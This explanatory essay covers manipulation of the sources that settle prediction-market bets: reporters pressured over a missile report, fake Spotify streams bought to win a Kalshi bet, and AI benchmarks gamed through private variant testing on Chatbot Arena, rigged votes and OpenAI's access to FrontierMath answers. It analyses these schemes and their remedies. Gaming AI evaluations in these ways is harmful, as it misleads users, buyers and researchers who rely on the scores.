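Published figures for the sum at stake range from $14 million to $23 million, probably because betting continued as the stories came out. Fabian's figure of more than $14 million accompanies a screenshot from 16 March. Parameter (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, gave $17 million a day later, and CTech gave $23.1 million that week. These figures look like total trading volume, which counts a contract again each time someone resells it and so overstates what bettors could lose.

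The Post's analysis of the trading data found that only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors added another $7 million during the dispute that followed. They therefore staked nearly all the money after Fabian had published. The Post's total is about half of Fabian's, perhaps because the two count trades differently.

The dispute began when a Discord user noticed that the Israeli army's daily report listed no missile strikes for 10 March. Polymarket sends contested outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. According to CTech's report on a later dispute, the vote takes two to three days, and each holder's vote is weighted by the number of tokens they commit. The Post notes that people who bet late were really betting on how these mostly anonymous voters would decide.

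In the manipulator's condition, d × Q > cost, the dispute raised both terms on the left. Q grew because more money was at stake, and d grew because the voters were now unsure, so one reporter's wording, which would make no difference to an obvious outcome, might settle the matter. If the difference between winning and losing was $900,000 for Haim's group, an edit that raised the chance of "No" by ten percentage points was worth $90,000 to them, while the emails and the forged screenshot cost almost nothing.

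The contract's deadline probably explains the hurry in Daniel's emails. "No" would win unless somebody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, so a false correction had to last only until Thursday. If the paper had restored the true version on Friday, it would not have helped anyone who had bet on "Yes".

Fabian may have been wrong about the missile, though he had good grounds for what he wrote. He told the Post the army had confirmed the warhead verbally, while an army spokesperson said there was no further information. He also said he would not usually follow up on such a minor blast. Aviv's first email was a polite request to check a fact, which newspapers ought to welcome. But after the bribes and threats, Fabian could hardly have published a correction, even a true one, without seeming to have given in.

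Trading was still open on 16 March, and "Yes" was the strong favourite. *War and Prediction Markets* (2026), an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, describes the market as resolved by 18 March and treats Fabian's report as the evidence for "Yes".

### A song that was first for one day

Kalshi took bets on which artists would have a number-one song on Spotify in the United States in June 2026. An artist had only to top any one of that month's daily charts, according to Robinhood's *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, a page where the broker's customers could buy the contract. The payout usually came within an hour. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) and several other reports describe the contract as a bet on the most-streamed song of the month, which would have been much harder to achieve.

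Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" had spent weeks in the top five without reaching first place, and in the last week of June traders gave it about a 2.5 percent chance of getting there. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that its streams rose by nearly 70 percent between Sunday 28 June and Monday 29 June, taking it from fourth to first. Monday's chart came out on Tuesday, and Kalshi paid the winners the same day. On Wednesday Spotify removed streams it did not believe came from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026).

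The fullest account is *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* by Caleb Davies (2026), a trader who studies Spotify's data and had bet $4,500 against Todd. He puts the number of streams removed at 523,000, enough to have left the song in fourth place. He also reports that open interest in "Earrings" (the bets still outstanding) grew from $2,000 to over $70,000 in the days before the jump.

These figures allow a rough test of whether the scheme would be profitable. Suppose each dollar of open interest was one contract paying a dollar, and a single buyer held all 68,000 new contracts. Fake streams raised the chance of winning from 2.5 percent to nearly 100, so d was about 0.975 and d × Q was about $66,000. That is nearly 13 cents for each of the 523,000 streams. Fraudsters have run bots just to collect royalties, which are generally well under a cent per play, so a fake play must cost less than that.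 At half a cent each, the streams would cost about $2,600.

Nobody outside Kalshi knows how many people held those contracts. But someone with only a tenth of them would still have gained about $6,600, more than twice the cost of the streams. A one-in-ten risk of getting caught would deter someone who held all 68,000 only if the penalty was more than $600,000.

The contracts were also cheap. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*, citing the Financial Times, reports that bets placed during the preceding week returned about 20 times the money staked. A contract bought at 2.5 cents returns 40 times its price, so the average buyer may have paid closer to 5 cents.

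### Who bought the streams

Spotify has confirmed that the song received artificial streams but has not said who was behind them or why, according to Complete Music Update. There is no suggestion that Todd or his label took part. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* points out that nobody has hard evidence against Kalshi's traders either.

The evidence that an unidentified trader bought the extra streams is circumstantial but fairly good. Almost all the streams came from the United States, where they would count towards the chart named in the contract, and they arrived just after a rush of bets on a song that few people expected to win. People also buy fake streams to promote a song, but a promoter would have less reason to confine them to one country.

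Davies calculated that the odds of such a jump happening by chance were one in 77 octillion, and many reports repeated the figure. Such calculations usually assume that daily changes follow a bell curve, which isn't true of songs that suddenly go viral, so the figure doesn't show whether bots or a popular video caused the jump.

Davies had first suspected a different trader. Over the weekend he saw strange American surges in two other songs, by Olivia Dean and Drake, and found a Polymarket account holding more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and 20,000 on Drake. Four years earlier, someone with the same username had advertised a stream-boosting service on Reddit. But neither song reached first place in those last days of June, and Polymarket offered no contract on "Earrings", the song that did, so the account's holdings there don't link it to that song. Kalshi's records would show who bought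 "Earrings" and when. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told Davies that it saw no evidence of anyone benefiting suspiciously. By late July Kalshi had not published findings.

### The trader who noticed

Davies had money at risk on all three songs. A win for Dean would have cost him $13,000 and a win for Drake $17,000, so he had good reason to check the daily figures of some 200 songs. On Monday he found that 195 of them had fewer streams on Sunday than on Saturday, as is normal, while the two he suspected had more. He sent his evidence to Spotify and Kalshi that day and asked Kalshi to delay the payout.

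On Tuesday, after "Earrings" came first, he wrote again. DeNault replied six hours later that only Spotify could verify the numbers and that there were plausible innocent explanations. Kalshi paid out within minutes. Davies says that if only Spotify could verify the numbers, Kalshi should have asked Spotify before paying out.

The bets therefore motivated the detective work and probably the fraud too. This policing is lopsided, because a trader who noticed the same surge while holding "Earrings" would have had good reason to say nothing. The people who wrote to Fabian were also traders disputing a source that was about to cost them money. But they wanted the published record changed, whereas Davies sent evidence to the exchange and to the company that could check it, and asked them to wait.

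Kalshi argues that betting makes people better at rejecting false information. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), its spokesman says a fake election poll hardly moved prices because traders lose money when they act on bad information. That is a fair point about polls, because the election result decides who wins the bet. But the bet on "Earrings" was decided by the chart itself, so a trader who knew the streams were fake could profit only by betting that Spotify would count them.

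### Changing how bets are settled

The simplest remedy is to wait longer before paying out. Spotify removed the streams one day after Kalshi paid, though Davies says Kalshi took three days to pay out on a song by Olivia Rodrigo in June and more than a week on one by Michael Jackson. A delay ties up the winners' money, but a few days' wait is a minor drawback.

The Fabian case shows how delaying settlement can do harm. Polymarket kept betting open during the dispute, so each day brought in more money and gave more people a reason to write to Fabian. An exchange that postpones settlement should also suspend trading on the bet.

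Waiting would not have been enough for "Earrings" either. According to Davies, Spotify never revises past daily charts, so the song is still number one for 29 June. The contract depended only on whether Todd had topped a daily chart, and read literally, he had. Kalshi needed a rule for cases where the source disowns a number but leaves it published.

Kalshi had already done something similar. When people disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl, it settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 for "No" (Fortune, 2026). It did much the same after the death of Iran's leader Ali Khamenei and reimbursed people who had bought later at higher prices, according to Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. If Kalshi had settled "Earrings" at its price before the rush, about 2.5 cents, anyone who had paid 5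 cents would have lost half their money and the cost of the bots.

But a trader about to lose everything could exploit a rule like this by buying some clumsy fake streams for the leading song, reporting them, and getting part of the stake back. The exchange would have to limit cancellations to results that the fake streams had changed. It would also have to publish the rule before anyone bets. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes the anger of traders who believed Polymarket had clarified its terms after they had bet, including one who had spent about $35,000.

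Using several sources helps only if they are independent. The Beit Shemesh bet already relied on official confirmation or a consensus of the media, according to CTech, yet bettors still pressured one man, partly because other outlets were repeating him. Daniel complained that an Indian news site was already quoting his report. Adding more reporters as sources would also give bettors more people to threaten. A Spotify chart has no second source, because only Spotify counts its plays.

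Basing a bet on a better question can help more than adding a second source. If Kalshi had asked about the whole month's streams, a manipulator might have had to repeat Monday's push every day. That would take nearly 16 million fake plays, which at half a cent each would cost about $78,000, more than all the "Earrings" contracts could pay. The same reasoning applies to bets on which company leads Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes.

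None of this compensates the source, which never agreed to settle bets. In the spring, Kalshi's co-founder said people had wagered $500 million on its music contracts in about three and a half months, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026). Spotify, which had no partnership with either exchange, told both to remove its logo, and a person at Spotify said the company would add checks before publishing its charts. An exchange could instead pay a source and agree with it on how to handle suspect data, and Kalshi's arrangement with The Weather Company might allow for that. A war reporter who accepted such a contract would give readers a reason to doubt every report.

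The remaining option is not to offer the question. American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (Katten, 2026), but they certify this themselves (Wilkins, *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi*, 2026). In June the CFTC proposed rules that would bar contracts on war, assassination and terrorism. For other contracts, it would weigh the risk of manipulation, weaknesses in how they settle, and leaks by insiders, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, but its press release did not describe the provisions (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026).

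Banning bets makes more sense for missile strikes than for songs. An exchange can make a false chart unprofitable with a pause and a correction rule, and if these fail, the worst result is that money moves between gamblers. But any settlement rule that depends on war reporting leaves a reason to threaten reporters, who bear the harm even though they never placed a bet.

American rules may not reach the bet that caused Fabian's trouble, because Polymarket ran it on its international platform. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2026 differ on this point. The DEATH BETS Act would bar CFTC-registered exchanges from listing contracts on war or death, while the sponsors of the BETS OFF Act say it would also crack down on offshore platforms.

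## Chatbot Arena: a leaderboard where companies choose which scores to show

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. AI companies cared a great deal about it before anybody could bet on it, whereas few people outside the music business cared which song topped Spotify's daily chart until exchanges took bets on it. Companies can privately test unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, see how each one scores, and release only the one they like.

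LMSYS, a research organisation, used to run the site, which later became LMArena and now calls itself Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also chooses which two models to compare, which makes it harder for visitors to vote for a favourite company.

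Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their wins and losses. Each AI model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model that is 100 points ahead wins 64 percent of the time. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly. If A beats B in 60 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 60 out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing. Multiplying them gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, so A should beat C about 69 times in 100.

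The top models have very similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58 percent of the time. By the formula above, that is a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding that dropping 0.003 percent of the votes changed which model came first.

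Hays and colleagues point out that a high place is valuable because buyers use the ranking to choose between models and investors use it to choose between companies. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds downloads, citations and public trust to the rewards of winning a benchmark. Arena also gives companies conversations from the tests of their unreleased models, and these show what real users ask and which answers they prefer.

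### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of how Arena treated different companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that had learned while submitting its own models that others were testing in private. They combined Arena's published records with a sample of votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025 and the prompts Cohere's models had received.

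"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified who made the anonymous models by asking them, and counted only those that answered consistently. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The paper found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

The researchers also tested the method by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that could choose the higher score would have gained several places each time, in the first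 case without improving the model.

Private testing also gives companies data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 percent with one variant on the site to 19.4 percent with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received less than a third. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 percent of the battles, compared with a high of 3.3 percent for Reka, a small startup.

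"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether Arena data helps by training three versions of a small model on the same amount of material, with none, 30 percent or 70 percent of it from Arena. Each version was tested on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 42.7 percent with the smaller share and 49.9 percent with the larger. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Repeated questions probably contribute to the gain, since about 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

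Singh and colleagues' last complaint was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models to users without saying so. It listed only 47 models as retired. Dropping models can distort the ranking because the questions change over time. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80 percent of the total to nearly half in less than two years. A model dropped early keeps a rating based on the old questions, and the site still uses its results to rate the models it was compared with. Arena had retired or sidelined 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. That difference is fairly small, so the secrecy seems the more serious problem.

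### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a company tests N variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each variant gets different prompts, opponents and voters. Measure each score by how many standard deviations it lies above the true level, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all N do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. The best score is equally likely to be above or below x when

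Φ(x)^N = 1/2

For ten variants, Φ(x) has to be 0.933, so x is 1.5. For 27 variants, it has to be about 0.975, so x is just under 2. The averages are similar, at 1.54 and 2.0. So a company that publishes only true scores will still overstate its model by about two standard deviations if it publishes the best of 27 equally good variants.

If a model wins about half its battles, its win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy. That corresponds to 11 rating points.

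| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | The same in rating points, after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

At three points per place, 22 points equals about seven places. More votes reduce the error. In early 2025 Arena waited for 2,000 votes before it announced a score, and with that many votes, the excess for 27 variants is about 16 points.

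In practice, some variants are better than others. Suppose their true levels have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the chance error. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 15.6 points, and the best of 27 scores is about 31 points above the average variant. About half of that lead is luck and will disappear as new people vote. The rest will last because Arena's voters do prefer this variant.

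### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of the critique but did not dispute the count of 27 variants.

LMArena's best objection is about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raised scores by 100 points or more. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the gain is proportional to that spread. (One version of their paper gives both 100 points for ten variants and 50 points for 20.) LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as more votes came in. The method above gives 14 points for the same case, so 11 is believable. But even 11 points would move a model up nearly four places, because the scores in this ranking are so close together.

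LMArena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was noise. This is correct, because with a chance error of 11 points, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that tests many variants and keeps the best one benefits from this noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

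LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any company could test as many variants as it liked, if the site had capacity, and that larger companies tested more because they built more. It said that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. That April, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, did quote a rule allowing anonymous tests. However, LMArena promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" in future that every company could test several variants, which suggests that this hadn't been clear before and that some startups may not have known they could.

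LMArena was right that the 112 percent gain was measured on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI model as the judge, and not by human votes on the site. Singh and colleagues had defended using Arena-Hard by noting that it ranks models almost exactly as Chatbot Arena does. That similarity provides less support than it seems to, because two tests can give similar rankings for ordinary models but different results for a model trained to do well on one of them.

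The two sides also counted open models differently. LMArena put their share at 40.9 percent and said the other side's estimate of 8.8 percent left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of the best.

Both sides had something to gain from this argument. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and so does the Allen Institute for AI, where some of the other critics worked. Arena needs companies to keep sending it models. Still, it took a competitor to do the research, much as it took a trader with money at risk to check Spotify's numbers. A neutral academic probably would not have noticed the private tests or had models to submit.

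### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena's broadest defence was that everyone benefits when private testing helps companies find their best model, but this is true only if the companies release that model to the public.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score that had put its Maverick model in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had customised to please human voters, not the version that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could judge the answers for themselves. It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

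This drop is too large for luck to explain. Voters really did prefer the experimental version, so new votes would not have corrected its score. Nearly all of its gain was the lasting kind in the calculation above, but Meta's customers did not get that version.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved. His account should be treated with some caution, since he was leaving on bad terms to found his own startup, and his quoted remarks are about benchmarks in general. But they are consistent with what Arena had already established about Maverick.

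### What Arena has changed

Arena tightened several rules after these disputes. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that their frequent appearances no longer distort the scores, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new people have voted. How much this helps depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a model gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to those, about 7 of the 22 points remain.

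As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before its model is public to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This rule directly addresses what Meta did. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. The policy seems to have changed in another way during 2026, because the April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned showing new and leading models more often and the later version does not.

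But companies may still test several variants in private, and Arena still gives the results only to them. They can withdraw a variant at any time. With a public model, nobody can stop the test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 private tests alongside more than 400 public models, but readers can't tell from this total which company ran 27 tests and which ran one.

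### Bets on the leaderboard

By January 2025, Polymarket was taking bets on which company would have the top model on Arena at the end of the month. According to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, the winner of the January 2026 bet would be the company with the highest Arena score at noon in New York on the 31st, with ties broken alphabetically. Google won with the highest score.

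Accrue puts the total trading volume at $29.0 million for January and $22.5 million for February. The January figure probably exaggerates how much people cared about the result. More than half of it was on Meituan and Mistral, two companies that did not win, and only $1.7 million was on Google. Some traders may have been buying "No" on companies with almost no chance of winning, for a tiny but nearly certain return.

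Arena tells a company how its unreleased models have done, so employees who want to bet can learn roughly where a model will rank before the public does, much as the Google engineer allegedly knew the search list. They may also be able to affect the result by influencing which variant is released. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, lists 2026 bets on the score that the next model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series would have when it joined the leaderboard. The thresholds were 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 and 1,550, and the model scored between 1,530 and 1,540. The ten-point gap between thresholds is smaller than LMArena's own estimate of what a company can gain by testing many variants. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or another company chose a variant to win a bet.

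People with no connection to an AI company can also try to win these bets by voting. In early 2025 an anonymous trader claimed on a forum to have skewed Arena's votes and profited on two of the bets. People who read the post put the profit at between $10,000 and $15,000. Arena said its defences would have stopped such an attempt, and the forum removed the post at Arena's request. Neither account has been verified. Some readers noticed that Arena described its defences in general without saying whether they had caught these votes. That omission is weak evidence that the votes got through, and the trader may have made the claim for attention.

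Research from the same year suggests the claim was at least possible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) estimated that an attacker could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes. The estimate comes from tests on an offline copy of the site and applies only if the site has no protection against bots and similar abuse. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, co-wrote the paper, so Arena evidently took the problem seriously. Another team experimented on about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

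Arena already had limits on voting and checks against bots, and has since added to them. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that removes conversations where a user tries to find out which model is answering, and in September it began discarding votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently across all votes. These changes have probably made manipulation harder, but outsiders can't check by how much, and Arena has good reason not to describe its filters in detail. The experiments in *Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November 2026, still moved models up a ranking based on people's preferences.

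Betting on Arena rankings makes them harder to defend against manipulation. A company that cheats on Arena risks its reputation with customers, as Meta found. An anonymous bettor has no such reputation to lose and cares only that the company he backed wins. He also needs the false ranking to last only until the bet is settled, whereas a company wants to stay near the top for months.

### Why silence about private tests tells readers nothing

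Unravelling hasn't happened here because readers can't check what a company tells them about its private tests, or even whether it ran any. If it had, companies that had tested only a few variants would have hurried to say so.

Suppose that half the companies test one model and the other half test 27 equally good variants, and that readers know this but can't tell which companies did which. The best score of 27 is on average 22 points too high, so the fairest correction is to take 11 points off every score. A company that tested once then gets 11 points less than it deserves, and a company that tested 27 times keeps 11 points it didn't earn. The first company would like to announce that it ran a single test, but it can't prove to anyone outside Arena that it ran no others. Both companies therefore stay silent about how many variants they tested, and readers still can't tell them apart.

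Arena knows how many variants each company tested and could print that number next to each score. Even if it only offered to confirm the number for companies that asked, unravelling could begin, and readers could soon assume that any company that stayed silent had tested a great many. The scores of the rejected variants could stay private, because readers mainly need the count to judge how much luck might have raised a score.

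In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models at the same time, so readers would have learned something about the number of tests. Instead, it introduced a "preliminary" mark for any model tested anonymously before its release. This is stricter, because it covers companies that tested only two or three variants, but it doesn't distinguish them from a company that tested 27. According to Particle News, LMArena also resisted disclosing which unpublished models companies had tested. That is understandable, because companies might take their models elsewhere if LMArena revealed their plans, but publishing only the number of models tested, after release, would reveal much less.

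Even a count of the variants a company tests on Arena would leave out any it had already rejected after paying its own voters to compare them. Those earlier tests can help the company find the variant that Arena's users will like best, though they can't give it a lucky score on Arena itself.

Hays and colleagues suggest a different remedy that removes the gain from submitting extra copies. Each company would have to rank its own models before seeing the votes. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both would get the lower of the two scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked its first copy of Aya-Vision-8B above the second, and the first had then scored 1,052 and the second 1,069. Both would get 1,052, so Cohere would gain nothing from the second copy's luck. If the first copy had scored 1,069 instead, Cohere would have kept that score, but it could have got the same score by submitting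 the first copy alone. The remedy would work only if Arena included every variant that a company tests. Otherwise, companies could test in private first and leave out the unlucky variants.

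## FrontierMath: who paid for the exam and who could see it

Visitors to Chatbot Arena make up their own questions, so no company can have a full list in advance. Most benchmarks use a fixed set, which a company could train on if it got the answers. The research institute Epoch AI meant to prevent this with FrontierMath, a secret set of very hard math problems. In January 2025 Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions.

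### What a secret problem is worth

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of original problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another exact object that a computer can check, and a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. Leading models already scored over 90 percent on two older mathematics tests, but none of the six that Epoch tried solved more than 2 percent of these problems.

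An unpublished problem of this kind normally matters little to anyone but its author, who might set it to a graduate student and would lose nothing by telling a colleague the answer. Once companies compare their models on it, having the answer can raise a model's score by a fraction of a percentage point, and customers and investors read those scores. Epoch therefore had the authors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems or write them up in shared online editors. Its job advertisements offered between $300 and $1,000 per problem.

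On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, and it used the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The previous best was 2 percent. OpenAI probably ran o3 on the 180 problems in the November version, so o3 solved about 42 more problems than the previous best model. At the advertised rates, those 42 problems cost at most $42,000.

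### Who owned the problems and who could read them

Neither Epoch's November announcement nor the first four versions of the accompanying paper mentioned OpenAI. In the fifth version, posted on the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not disclose that OpenAI could read the problems. OpenAI's access became widely known a month later, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been informed, as Fortune (2025) reported.

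Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had all the questions, and the solutions to all but 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

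The 50 withheld solutions also caused some confusion. In January, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, described a held-out set, unseen by OpenAI, "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing the set. OpenAI was also going to see its questions, though not the solutions. Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4 (the original 300 are Tiers 1–3), and kept some of these from OpenAI entirely.

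| Date | What Epoch had made public about OpenAI's role | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Nothing | None |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI had given "support" | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI owned the problems and could read most solutions | 50 solutions, in preparation |
| Spring 2026 | The same, with exact numbers | 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, and 20 whole problems in Tier 4 |

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Even a written promise would still allow a company to test every experimental model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. The score would gradually come to overstate the model's ability on other mathematics, even though the model never saw an answer. A company gains on Arena in a similar way when it tests 27 variants and releases the best one.

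After the dispute began, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote more broadly that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". If that is accurate, it rules out this kind of selection as well as training.

### Three different complaints

People who were angry about FrontierMath were often angry about different things, and Epoch's apology dealt with some of them better than others.

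The mathematicians complained that nobody had told them who they were working for. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and had told many of them nothing. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only ahead of the o3 announcement. But Epoch acknowledges that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Someone willing to write a problem for $500 to help an independent institute track AI might have refused, or asked for more, if they had known that the buyer was a company that wanted to measure its own models. Contributors who learned this afterwards could no longer make that choice. Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start, particularly with the mathematicians.

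OpenAI had tested o3 itself, on problems whose answers it held, and Epoch had not checked the result. Many people who read the score on 20 December thought that o3 had been tested on problems no company had seen. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems. Under the unravelling argument, readers should have treated Epoch's silence about its funder as a bad sign, but they didn't know there was a funder with access to the answers. As with the silent companies in Dye's model, they could not tell a benchmark with a secret owner from one without.

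This complaint is the easiest to fix, and Epoch has largely fixed it. It promised to disclose sponsorship and access agreements in future and added a conflict-of-interest statement to the original announcement. When xAI, another AI company, paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result regardless, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

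OpenAI's rivals could complain about unequal access. OpenAI could test an unfinished model on the problems every day, see which ones it failed, and read how a mathematician had solved them, while Google and Anthropic had to wait for Epoch to give them a score. Disclosing OpenAI's access does not make access equal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

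In OpenAI's defence, Epoch had approached several potential funders, and hundreds of problems at this level are expensive. OpenAI also has a real reason to keep the answers out of its training data, because a company needs a hard test it hasn't trained on to tell whether its models are improving. It has much less reason to avoid using the test to guide research, since that is what an internal test is for. The access has not kept OpenAI ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

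### Did the answers help o3?

On 18 April 2025 Epoch published results from its own test of the o3 model OpenAI had just released. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model scored about 10 percent, well short of the 25 percent OpenAI had claimed in December. Many people took this as a sign that the earlier score was inflated.

The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's lower one is weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model got far more computing time per problem than it would for ordinary users. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matches Epoch's. Epoch also tested the model on 290 problems instead of 180, and probably with a less powerful set of tools around it.

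The low score counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. If o3 had memorised half the answers to the 180 earlier problems, and the 290 included nearly all of these, it would have got about 90 right from memory alone, or 31 percent. It scored 10 percent, so it had clearly not done this. Glazer also read the working from a high-scoring run by o3-mini, a smaller model, which OpenAI had reported at 32 percent and Epoch had measured at 11. He found extremely long chains of reasoning in which the model caught its own mistakes and backtracked, which does not look like reciting an answer. Only six weeks passed between the announcements of the benchmark and o3, though OpenAI may have received some problems earlier.

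None of this rules out the subtler possibility that OpenAI used the scores to choose between versions of a model. The best public test for that compares a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with its results on the rest. Epoch chose the withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3 at random, so the two groups should be about equally hard. If a model does much better on the first group, it has probably benefited from OpenAI's access to the solutions.

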